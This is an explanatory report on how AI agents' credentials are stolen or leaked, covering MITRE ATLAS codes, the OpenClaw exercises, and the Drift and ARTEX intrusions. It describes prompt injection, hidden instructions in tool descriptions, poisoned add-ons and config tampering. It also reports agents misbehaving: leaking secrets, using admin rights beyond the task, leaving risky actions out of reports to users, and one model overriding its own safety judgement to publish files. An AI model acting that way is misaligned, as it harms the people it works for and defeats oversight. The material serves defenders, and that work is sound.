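Maturity has three levels. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), which introduced the field, defines Feasible as shown to work in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means a red team or other authorised test has made the technique work against a realistic system, and Realized means a real attacker has used it. Each case study has a related label, Exercise or Incident. The OpenClaw case is an Exercise because O'Reilly was testing and reported what he found.

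### The codes for stealing credentials

Credential Access (TA0013) covers attempts to steal account names, passwords and other credentials. MITRE points out that an intruder with legitimate credentials is harder to detect and can create more accounts.

| Code | Name | Where the secret is, or how the attacker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| T0055 | Unsecured Credentials | In files, settings or other places on a system where someone left it unprotected |
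| T0082 | RAG Credential Harvesting | In internal documents that an AI system has indexed for searching |
| T0083 | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | In the agent's own settings, which hold logins for its tools |
| T0090 | OS Credential Dumping | In the memory or stored logins of a machine the attacker already controls |
| T0098 | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | In data that the agent's tools can fetch, such as mail, chat or shared files |
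| T0106 | Exploitation for Credential Access | Through a programming error in the software |
| T0113 | Steal Web Session Cookie | In the browser, as the cookie that keeps a user logged in |

RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation. A RAG system searches an index of documents for passages that match a question and adds them to the text the model reads.

Suppose the password that Maria's agent uses for the customer database is in three places: the agent's configuration file, where Maria put it when she set up the connection; an old message that a colleague posted in the team's chat; and an onboarding guide that her company has indexed along with its other documents.

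An attacker who opens the configuration file gets the password without involving the model, which is T0083. An attacker who can instruct the agent could have it search the chat for messages about the database. This is T0098 because one of the agent's tools fetched the secret. If the attacker asks how new staff connect to the database and the agent answers with a passage from the indexed guide, that is T0082. This last method may require only an ordinary user's access to the agent.

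The remedies also differ. For T0083, Maria can move the password to a secret store. For T0098, she can limit the agent's chat tool to the one channel it posts in. For T0082, someone has to remove the password from the guide and then rebuild the index, which may still contain the old text. The company has to change the password in all three cases.

MITRE does not always assign codes by where credentials are stored. In an exercise by the security firm Invariant Labs, hidden instructions in an MCP tool's description led an agent to read the user's SSH key, which is used to log in to other computers, and then the file that holds the agent's MCP settings. MITRE coded the SSH key as T0055 and the settings file as T0098. By MITRE's own definitions, the settings file is agent configuration, which points to T0083.

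MITRE may have chosen the code by how the credentials were taken, since the agent's tool read them. But the same kind of tool also read the SSH key. Two analysts could therefore code the same theft differently, and searching incident records for T0083 alone will miss some thefts of credentials from agent settings.

The remaining codes describe thefts that don't depend on an agent, although the attacker may be after an agent's credentials. A July 2025 incident is an example of T0055. Someone found a GitHub token with too much access in the build settings of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, and used it to add code telling an agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in a release four days later, but a syntax error kept it from running. T0083 would not fit because the token was in the settings of the build system, not those of an agent.

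T0106 covers another OpenClaw case. The security firm DepthFirst showed that when an owner clicked a link, OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from it without checking and sent its access token to that server. Storing passwords carefully would not have protected the token.

T0090 applies once an attacker is on the machine, for example when malware copies an access token from a running program's memory. Keeping secrets out of files does not prevent this, because a program must hold a credential in memory while using it.

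MITRE added T0113 on 30 June 2026. A session cookie proves that a user has already logged in, so a thief who has it may not need the password or the second login factor. A stolen cookie can also open an agent's control panel. Cybernews researchers showed how such a theft could work against Lenovo's support chatbot. They got the bot to write harmful web code into its chat history. When a human support agent opened the conversation, the browser ran the code and sent out that person's session cookie.

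In the July 2026 release, MITRE rates T0082, T0083, T0090, T0098, T0106 and T0113 all as Demonstrated.

### The steps before and after a theft

Other codes cover how an attacker prepares and what happens after the credential is stolen. Investigators need to distinguish these stages from the theft because each calls for a different response.

MITRE uses T0002.002 when an attacker collects published agent configurations. The security firm HiddenLayer did this before testing OpenClaw, taking files from the project's public repository to learn how the agent worked. Such files need not contain secrets. T0095.000, Code Repositories, which MITRE added in April 2026, covers searching public repositories for information about a victim. MITRE's description says this information can include leaked agent credentials, so it covers how an attacker would find the settings files that Apiiro and Hush Security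 counted on GitHub.

T0084, Discover AI Agent Configuration, covers learning which tools, data and triggers an agent has. An attacker can learn this from a dashboard or a file, or by asking the agent what it can do. Reading one configuration file counts as both T0084 and T0083 if the file lists the tools and contains their passwords.

After a theft, the attacker may log in with the stolen credentials, which is T0012, Valid Accounts, or present a stolen token in place of a login, which is T0091.000, Application Access Token. MITRE does not keep these codes strictly apart either, and used T0012 for the step in which DepthFirst's script authenticated with the stolen OpenClaw token.

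T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration, means changing the agent's settings, for example to redirect its output, add hidden instructions or turn off security controls. In HiddenLayer's test, a malicious web page led OpenClaw to run a script that added instructions to a file the agent reads with its system prompt. From then on, the agent fetched tasks from HiddenLayer's server whenever its owner greeted it. Replacing every key without restoring that file would have given the new keys to an agent that still fetched those tasks. After an exposure, the owner therefore needs to rotate the credentials and compare the configuration with a copy made before the exposure.

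### The OpenClaw case, step by step

ATLAS divides O'Reilly's test into ten steps. He carried out the first seven and could have carried out the last three. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw that matched techniques with mitigations. The table below uses the mitigations from that investigation for steps 3, 4 and 6. For the other steps, the table gives the ATLAS mitigation whose description fits most closely.

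| Step | What happened | Tactic | Code | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Located panels reachable from the internet | Reconnaissance | T0000, Search Open Technical Databases | M0032, Segmentation of AI Agent Components |
| 2 | Passed the login through the proxy mistake | Initial Access | T0049, Exploit Public-Facing Application | M0019, Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production |
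| 3 | Read keys and tokens in the configuration | Credential Access | T0083, Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | M0026, M0027 and M0028, permissions for privileged agents, single-user agents and tools |
| 4 | Gave the agent orders in the chat window | Execution | T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | M0020, Generative AI Guardrails; M0030, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data |
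| 5 | Obtained the system prompt | Discovery | T0069.002, System Prompt | M0020, Generative AI Guardrails |
| 6 | Had the agent print its environment variables | Credential Access | T0098, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | M0026, M0027 and M0028, as in step 3 |
| 7 | Had the agent run commands as root | Privilege Escalation | T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | M0026, Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration |
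| 8 | Could have changed or deleted chat history | Defense Evasion | T0092, Manipulate User LLM Chat History | M0031, Memory Hardening |
| 9 | Could have copied conversations and files | Exfiltration | T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means | M0027, Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration |
| 10 | Could have sent messages as the owner | Impact | T0048.003, User Harm | M0027, Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration |

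Two of the codes fit poorly. T0000 covers searches of research papers and technical documentation. T0095, Search Open Websites/Domains, is a closer match because it covers searches that identify the software a victim runs. For step 4, MITRE chose the code for indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions reach the model inside other material such as a web page, but according to MITRE's own description of the step, O'Reilly typed his directly into the chat window.

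Mitigation M0030 restricts an agent's tools once untrusted material enters its context, but text typed into the owner's control panel does not look untrusted. A filter that blocks credentials in the agent's replies might have helped in step 6, but not in step 3, because the configuration page never passed through the model.

### Which control would have changed the outcome

The most effective control comes at step 2, because every later step depended on the panel treating a stranger as the owner. Requiring a login for every connection, whatever machine it seemed to come from, would have stopped the rest of the sequence, as would keeping the panel off the public internet. Krebs on Security quotes James Wilson, enterprise technology editor at the security news show Risky Business, who would run such an agent only in a virtual machine on an isolated network, with strict firewall rules on traffic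 in and out. He thinks many people simply start it on their laptops.

The permission mitigations that MITRE assigns to T0083 and T0098 limit what someone can do with a credential once they have it, but they would not have kept O'Reilly from reading the configuration. Under M0027, which suits an agent that works for one person, the agent gets least privilege and its access is delegated from the user's account. A Slack token limited to one channel would have exposed only that channel. An address that links a new device to a Signal account is harder to restrict, because it applies to the whole account.

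Moving the keys from the configuration file to a secret store would have left the intruder less to read in step 3. It would not have helped in step 6 if the agent had received the keys from the store as environment variables. A credential broker would have kept the keys out of reach in both steps, but an intruder with access to the chat window could still have told the agent to send a message through the broker.

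Human approval (M0029) also offers less protection here than it appears to. In DepthFirst's test, the script used the stolen token to turn off OpenClaw's confirmation prompts, then made the agent's commands run on the host machine instead of in the container. An approval rule protects the owner only if the access used to run the agent doesn't also allow changing the rule.

Once a panel has been exposed, the owner has to rotate every credential that was in it. This is the most urgent step, but a defender who works only from the ATLAS list of mitigations would miss it. MITRE's definition of T0083 names secret managers and encrypted vaults as safer places for credentials, but none of the 37 mitigations in the July 2026 release is about storing or rotating secrets. The closest is M0012, Encrypt Sensitive Information, which gives AI models as its example of what to encrypt.

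O'Reilly now helps to secure the OpenClaw project, according to Resilient Cyber's *Hacking the OpenClaw Hype*. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover* describes later flaws found by the security company Cyera, including two that could have let an attacker extract credentials and sensitive files. The project has patched the flaws, and Cyera reported no attacks that used them.

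Some OpenClaw installations were also made without users' consent. Krebs on Security reports that an attacker used prompt injection and several other weaknesses to slip a malicious package into an official update of the coding assistant Cline, which then installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines. Users who didn't know about the installation couldn't secure its control panel or rotate its keys.

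### What MITRE's investigation adds

MITRE examined four OpenClaw cases from 25 January to 3 February 2026: the exposed control panels, a poisoned add-on, DepthFirst's one-click attack and HiddenLayer's hidden instructions. It mapped them in a single graph of attack paths and found that the recurring techniques were prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes these as chokepoints that adversaries rely on.

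The graph is limited evidence of what criminals do, because ATLAS labels all four cases as exercises. It records what security researchers chose to test over ten days, and techniques that are easy to demonstrate will appear often whether or not criminals favour them. The graph is more useful for showing how steps connect. O'Reilly's test read configuration, while DepthFirst's and HiddenLayer's rewrote it. O'Reilly read the settings file that held the credentials, but HiddenLayer's script changed a separate file that OpenClaw adds to its system prompt. An owner who protects only the settings file therefore leaves the other open to tampering.

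O'Reilly published the poisoned add-on, which carried hidden instructions, on OpenClaw's public registry of "skills", packages that extend what the agent can do. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The case study in ATLAS adds that O'Reilly had used a script to raise the download count, and that 16 different users had downloaded and run the add-on in its first eight hours. Those 16 users are a better measure of the attack's reach than the download count, which shows how easy it was to fake popularity.

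MITRE also presents the exposure as something new, because an open panel can now lead to a complete takeover of an agent. Bitdefender calls it a classic misconfiguration. Each is partly right. Administrators have long left control pages open, and the proxy mistake had nothing to do with language models. The agent added a single page with logins for many unrelated services and a program that could use them on request.

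### How the codes developed and what they leave out

MITRE added Credential Access to ATLAS in October 2023. It created T0082 and T0083 on 30 September 2025, as part of a set of agent techniques it developed with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* calls this the October 2025 update and counts 14 new techniques. That count matches the entries from T0080 to T0086 created that day if it includes the seven sub-techniques as well as the seven techniques. T0090 followed in late October, T0098 on 25 November and T0106 on 30 January 2026, five days after O'Reilly's test.

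An ATLAS code identifies a method but doesn't show how common or severe its use is. T0083 applies equally to a test key with no money behind it and to a token that opens a company's whole chat history. The maturity rating doesn't measure frequency or severity either, since a single attack is enough to make a technique Realized. T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, is rated Realized based partly on a fake MCP server for the email service Postmark that sent copies of users' mail to an attacker. T0083 is only Demonstrated, although GitGuardian found thousands of working keys in public MCP configuration files, because ATLAS requires evidence that an attacker used the technique. A Demonstrated rating is therefore no reason to leave a key in a configuration file.

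Teams that automatically map ATLAS codes to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, should check the links. ATLAS ties T0106 to T1211, the ATT&CK code for exploitation to evade defences, but the code for exploitation for credential access is T1212. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK also added techniques focused on AI, so an attack on an agent may now need codes from both catalogues.

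The largest gap is on the defensive side. D3FEND, another MITRE catalogue, links defensive techniques to attacks through digital artifacts, such as files or login sessions, that both act on. Its pages for *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* (T0083), *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* (T0098) and *RAG Credential Harvesting* (T0082) list no artifacts yet, so a security team that looks up defences for these codes in D3FEND will find none, though ordinary protections such as file permissions still work against these thefts.

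## Agents that disclose credentials during ordinary work

Agents also disclose credentials while doing the job their owner gave them, with no intruder on the system. In an April 2026 test by the identity company Okta, an agent typed its passwords into a web form. In November the security company NordLayer reported that a coding assistant had spent three weeks sending a company's production passwords to an outside AI service.

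*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* defines a leak as exposure of a credential to any recipient or channel that the tool's stated function neither declares nor requires. An agent that logs in to GitLab with a GitLab token is using the token properly. If it also sends the company's payroll password to an AI provider, it has leaked the password, even if the provider never looks at it.

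### The pie shop form

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes Okta's tests of OpenClaw agents running on several language models. In one test, the agent's only task was to fill in an inquiry form on a website built for a made-up pie business. The form asked for an email address and other routine customer details. The agent's system prompt mentioned a tool for managing credentials but did not tell it to reveal any. The agent entered its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens, in the email field.

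The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small "uncensored" model that lacks the usual restrictions. Okta doesn't report the number of runs or any result for a mainstream model on the same form, so the test shows that an agent can disclose passwords this way but not how often. Missing guardrails may not be the main cause, because a model that puts a list of passwords in an email field has also misunderstood the form, and small models make such mistakes more often.

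Okta's tests put mainstream models under more pressure. In two of them, an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to control the agent. In one, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the attacker a Wi-Fi password, because the owner had earlier chosen "always allow" for some entries in Apple's password store. In the other, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed to display a login token on the computer's screen but not in the chat. After a reset cleared its context, it sent the attacker a screenshot showing the token. In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a Gmail account when asked, then warned that the token was now exposed and needed replacing.

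Some agents refused, including a Claude-based agent that acknowledged it had live credentials in its context and would not write code that exposed them. Okta, which sells identity management for AI agents, published selected examples rather than rates.

### Ten readings of one settings file

The NordLayer case happened at a real company that TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* does not name. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's written instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a settings file, which also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

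The assistant opened the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to the outside company that runs the model. When it then started work in a fresh copy of the project, where the file was missing, it instead printed all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it told the engineer that it had leaked secrets into the session and advised replacing them.

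TechRadar reports no misuse of these passwords. NordLayer observed the sessions with its monitoring product, AI Scout, so it had a commercial reason to publicise them. But this kind of disclosure can happen without an unusual model or an attacker, and many projects keep several secrets in one file.

### From the file to the provider, and beyond

When an agent runs a command, the software around the model adds the command's output to the conversation. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the software normally resends the whole conversation at every step. If an agent prints a password at step 5 of a 40-step session, the model provider receives it 35 times, unless the software shortens the conversation.

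| Where the secret is | How it got there | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | A developer saved it | Move it, or block the agent from reading the file |
| Tool output | The agent ran a command that read the file | Remove the secret before the next request to the model |
| Model context, at the provider | The agent's software sent the conversation | Ask for deletion, and rotate the credential |
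| Transcripts and logs | The agent's software recorded the session | Delete the copies, and rotate the credential |
| The agent's memory | The agent wrote notes for later sessions | Delete the notes, and rotate the credential |

The owner can recall the secret only in the first two rows. Once a request reaches an outside provider, deleting the owner's copies doesn't remove the provider's, so the owner has to rotate the credential. A company that runs the model on its own machines avoids sending the secret outside but still has the later copies.

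File access rules and sandboxing may not keep credentials from an agent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a rule denying access to a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises, such as `cat` and `head`, but not a script that opens the file. A command run in a sandbox can still read Claude Code's environment variables.

GitGuardian sells a scanner that runs inside coding agents and checks for secrets, according to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026). It can block a prompt before the model receives it and a command before the agent runs it, but after a command has run, it only notifies the user. In the NordLayer case, that notification would have come too late if the scanner had failed to recognise the settings file before the agent read it.

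*SlotGuard* (2026) describes a tool for the second row of the table. The tool replaces each secret in the transcript with a placeholder, and software on the owner's computer restores the real value when a command needs it. Its developers found the problem in their own session logs. An agent debugging a program had listed the running processes, and the output included a key for Microsoft's Azure cloud inside a longer command, where scanners often miss secrets.

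Copies of credentials spread after a session ends. Cybernews reports that Apiiro's GitHub search also found secrets in agent memory files and in notes passed from one session to the next. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched the public posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings from 101 agents that matched API key formats. The study did not establish how many were working keys.

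Most output that agent add-ons print contains no secret. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined add-ons on OpenClaw's public registry. An automated check flagged 2,511 of them, about 5%, for possibly printing credentials into the agent's context. Reviewers checked the 433 with the clearest signs and found 22 that printed a real secret. From a sample of the rest, the study estimated about 125 more, bringing the total to roughly 0.3% of all the add-ons.

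### An attacker's text

Three causes can put a secret on this path, and each needs its own control. The best-measured cause is text that an attacker writes to deceive the agent.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) gave agents a store of fake account details for 15 invented services and a simulated browser. In 512 scenarios, the user asked the agent to log in at a given address. In another 256, the user asked it only to sort an inbox. Half of the scenarios in each set led to a phishing page, which imitates a real service to collect passwords, and the other half led to the genuine page. The researchers counted a leak when any stored value reached the wrong destination, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

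| Model | Leaked when told to log in | Failed to use a genuine page | Leaked when sorting mail | Failed to use a genuine page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

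A seventh model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, leaked credentials in 76.7% of the phishing cases when told to log in. The last column is weaker evidence of failure than the third, because a user who asks for a sorted inbox may not want the agent to log in anywhere.

The leak rate depended heavily on the type of deception. When told to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked the password in 9.4% of cases where the address was misspelled and 90.6% of cases where the address was correct but the connection was unencrypted. An unencrypted connection lets anyone on the network path read the password, but it doesn't send the password to an impostor. These cases account for about a third of the model's leaks in that setting, so its leak rate would be lower if only leaks to impostors were counted.

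### An instruction that covers too much

In the NordLayer case, the project's instructions directed the assistant to read a file containing four kinds of secret when it needed only one. Reading the file was a reasonable way to follow the instructions, and nobody deceived the assistant. The first ten exposures resulted from the instructions combined with the way the team stored its secrets.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two of its variants on 406 tasks. They planted marked fake credentials and checked nine places where these might turn up, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. In 146 of the tasks, credentials could leak across a boundary as the agent worked. Some of these tasks begin with a user request that needs the credential, while others involve a planted message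 or add-on, so the leak rates combine both causes.

On OpenClaw, the leak counted as a successful attack in 67.8% of these tasks with GPT-5.4, 60.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex, 44.5% with Gemini 3 Flash, 32.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure understates how often it leaked credentials. Each task's score starts at 1 and drops according to the weight of the credentials leaked. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.67, so it must have leaked something in at least about a third of the tasks.

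A hardened variant, SeClaw, cut GPT-5.4's rate to 14.4% but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 41.1%. Niu and colleagues explain that SeClaw replaced free-form messages with a tool that has a required text field, and some models that had been redacting credentials began filling the field with the real value.

### The agent's own choice

When the settings file was missing, the NordLayer assistant chose on its own to print the environment instead, just as the other agent chose what to enter in the pie shop form.

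*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) measured what agents do when an ordinary error blocks their task. Its 2,000 runs simulated faults such as missing files, refused permissions and broken links, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 runs (65%), the agent did something graders rated a medium or severe risk, and the agents left about half of these actions out of their reports to the user.

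The missing-file test is the closest to the NordLayer case. In 72 runs with GPT-5 across four agent programs, graders recorded 53 cases of agents accessing files outside the task and 29 of agents disclosing private content. Not all of these cases involved credentials. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same grading method flagged one action of medium severity and none that was severe, so the errors triggered the behaviour.

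One agent that lacked permission to read a file found that it had administrator rights and used them to print the whole environment, which contained the value it wanted and also the researchers' OpenAI key. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a similar accident. Dhuri's test software left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all four when it listed the environment during its task.

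Checking the finished work will not reveal such a leak. In an *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed a key to GitLab and still earned full marks for the assignment.

### Would better instructions be enough?

Instructions can change how agents handle credentials. Dhuri placed a one-page rules file in some test projects but not others. Without the file, the coding agent OpenCode, running on a DeepSeek model, found an access token in the project and used it in all five runs. With the file, the token reached the service in none of five runs. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, giving agents the official web address and telling them to check against it reduced leaks and increased completed logins for five of the seven models. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%.

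The project's text caused the first ten exposures at the NordLayer customer. A better instruction would probably have prevented them too, such as one telling the assistant to refer to the token by name in its commands instead of reading it.

General requests for caution work less well. When users in the inbox test worded their requests cautiously, the five commercial models leaked credentials in at most 3.1% of cases but completed at most 4.2% of the genuine logins. Organisations that need agents to log in will probably drop such wording.

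An instruction to work without asking for approval can also conflict with an agent's safety judgement. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 212 risky coding tasks, only some of which involved secrets. In one run, the model Kimi-K3 was about to make a company's internal files downloadable without a login. It wrote in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data and that it should pause. It then cited the instruction in OpenAI's Codex program to work without asking for approval, and published the files. In another run, it reasoned that the same instruction did not justify overriding a safety judgement, and stopped.

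Feng and colleagues counted a task as harmful if the agent caused harm in any of four attempts. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caused harm on 20.9% of tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex on 63.6%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm on 52.8% in Claude Code, so newer models can be much safer. The tests switched off the approval prompts and sandboxes that these programs offer, so a careful user should expect lower rates.

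An agent has to read a file before it can identify the contents as secret, and by then the model's provider has received them. The NordLayer assistant correctly advised replacing the passwords, but only after they had been disclosed. However it is worded, a rule against revealing credentials can stop the model from repeating a password in a message, but not from receiving it.

A control outside the model doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Dhuri put a filter in front of the service to block forbidden requests, and it stopped all 11 that agents sent. OpenCode sent one of them despite the rules file, using an administrator token it had found in a backup. The numbers are small, and because of a scripting error Dhuri never tested the rules file without the filter in these situations, so the study can't show how well the file would work alone.

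If the NordLayer customer had kept the GitLab token in its own file, the ten readings would have exposed only that secret. Starting the assistant in an environment without other passwords would have left it none to print when that file was missing. A credential broker would have kept even the GitLab token out of the model's context.

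## Stolen tokens in use: Salesloft Drift in 2025 and the Entra ID intrusion of 2026

In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from the maker of a website chatbot to copy customer records from companies that had installed the chatbot. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an AI agent found an application's password on GitHub and was taking data from a company's store of secrets five minutes after it began searching. In both cases the credentials were valid, so the services accepted the requests as if they came from the rightful holder.

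### What Drift's customers had delegated

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many companies used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Someone at each company approved the connection once, and Drift could then use tokens to reach the records without asking again.

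The Hacker News (2025) reported that intruders broke into Salesloft and stole OAuth tokens, including refresh tokens. Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks the intruders as UNC6395, found that they exported large volumes of data from Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, so the number that lost data may be lower.

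Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, was one of the companies affected. Hackread's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach Tied to Salesloft Drift and Salesforce* reports that the company used Drift to let website visitors contact its support staff. The stolen tokens gave the attackers access to Cloudflare's support cases in Salesforce, which included customers' contact details and the text of their correspondence. BeyondMachines' *Cloudflare reports customer data breach in Salesloft Drift supply chain attack* dates the first reconnaissance to 9 August and the theft to 12–17 August.

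Customers had pasted logs, tokens and passwords into their support requests to Cloudflare. Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity from them but rotated them all, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). It could not rotate the credentials customers had shared for other systems. CRN's *Cloudflare Says Customer Support Data Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach* quotes Cloudflare's advice that customers replace anything they had sent through support.

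The intruders were probably looking for such credentials. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports that they seemed more interested in Amazon cloud keys, passwords and VPN keys than in names and email addresses. The security companies Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium also lost customer data this way.

A chatbot that passes visitors to support needs permission to open new cases, but exporting the text of old cases takes a much broader permission. If the tokens had only allowed opening cases, the thieves would have had little to copy from Cloudflare. An hourly limit on how many records one connection can read would also have slowed them.

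### Twelve days to cut the connection

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. The revocation came twelve days after the earliest theft and two days after the last one that Google had dated. Cloudflare (2025) learned on 23 August that the breach had affected it, six days after the intruders had finished there.

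The first revocation did not cover the tokens Drift held for other services. According to the cloud security company Wiz, the intruders read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August through an integration called Drift Email. Google confirmed this only on 28 August. It revoked the tokens, disabled the integration and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. A company could follow that advice quickly only if it had a list of everything it had connected to Drift.

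### Why multi-factor login did not help

Multi-factor login requires a person to give a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. In an OAuth connection, it protects the approval step. After that, the service checks the token on each request and doesn't require a login. Drift's tokens worked without a person present, which made them useful to both the company and the thieves.

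Applications that log in for themselves can't answer a multi-factor prompt either. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*, which covers a separate 2026 intrusion, points out that multi-factor login, passkeys and biometrics for employees will not stop an attacker who holds valid application credentials.

Microsoft attributes an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for IT service companies, to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group tried more than 151,000 times to guess the passwords of 327 accounts and failed every time. But with the stolen credentials of four ConnectWise applications, it signed in to customers' systems more than 200 times in under four minutes.

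### Five minutes from a search to a key vault

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity service, which controls who can log in to an organisation's Microsoft 365 and Azure systems. Programs have accounts there too, known as service principals. A program often proves its identity with a client secret, which works like a password. It exchanges the secret for a short-lived access token and presents that token to the service it is calling.

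Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used an AI tool to search public GitHub repositories for such secrets and then sent agents into the organisations that owned them. The tool, ARTEX, is an open-source framework for penetration testing. The operator states a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised tests.

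Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, gives the timeline of the fastest case:

1. An agent began searching public GitHub and found the client secret of an application.
2. It signed in to Entra ID as that application.
3. Five minutes after the search began, it started taking data from Azure Key Vault, the service in which organisations keep passwords and keys.

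A batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed, and a corrected batch succeeded about 28 seconds later. The article presents this as proof that the agent worked without human help. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) reports a more cautious reading from Microsoft, that the sequences are consistent with an agent solving problems as it went. Infobae also notes that the five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average.

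The intrusion was timed from the start of the agent's search, so the figure doesn't show how long the owner had to react. The secret may have been on GitHub for days or years, and revoking it any time before the search would have stopped the intrusion.

It is also uncertain whether ARTEX was used in this case, although the wider campaign did use it. Help Net Security attributes the case to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft credits agentic software in general. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from 28 October a single network address was signing in to several organisations with stolen application credentials that were still valid.

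Even when keys are kept in a secret store, a program needs a credential to open it. Here that credential was the client secret, so anyone who found it could reach the vault's contents. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) lists vault secrets, storage keys and keys for AI services among the things the attackers took. The damage in each organisation depended on what its application could reach. An application that needs one secret should have permission to read only that one.

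The FBI published an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* traces that figure to Microsoft's data, so it isn't independent evidence. It also covers a different interval from Microsoft's five minutes, which ran from a search to obtaining data. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the FBI's advice includes scanning for exposed secrets, giving applications least privilege and limiting the rate of requests to business systems.

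### GitGuardian's test

An AI agent can find leaked secrets without a dedicated secret scanner. In GitGuardian's controlled test, an agent running on a copy of ARTEX without a scanner found eight of nine planted credentials using developers' ordinary search commands. GitGuardian also counted about 45 attack frameworks built around AI agents, and only four of them came with a secret scanner.

The model then declined to use what it had found, but such refusals protect the owner of a leaked key only if attackers choose models that refuse. The FBI examined attackers' copies of ARTEX and found that most ran on DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and had no observable guardrails when the operator described the work as penetration testing.

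GitGuardian gave the agent the repository, so the test doesn't show how quickly an agent would find it on GitHub.

### Two attackers and three kinds of credential

Suppose a credential for Maria's code repository appears in a public build log at 9:00, and nobody at her company notices. One attacker uses it at 9:05. Another finds the log three weeks later. The kind of credential determines what each attacker can do with it.

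| What leaked | Attacker at 9:05 | Attacker three weeks later | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An API key that never expires | Gets in | Gets in | Revocation stops the later attacker, and the earlier one only if it comes within five minutes |
| A one-hour access token | Gets in, unless the token was about to expire | Refused | Expiry stops the later attacker |
| A token bound to a private key that stayed on the agent's machine | Refused | Refused | The missing key stops both |

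The first attacker can use the one-hour token for up to 55 minutes, which is enough time for an automated attack. In the Azure intrusion that Biometric Update describes, an automated attacker tried to delete more than 100 storage accounts in about seven minutes.

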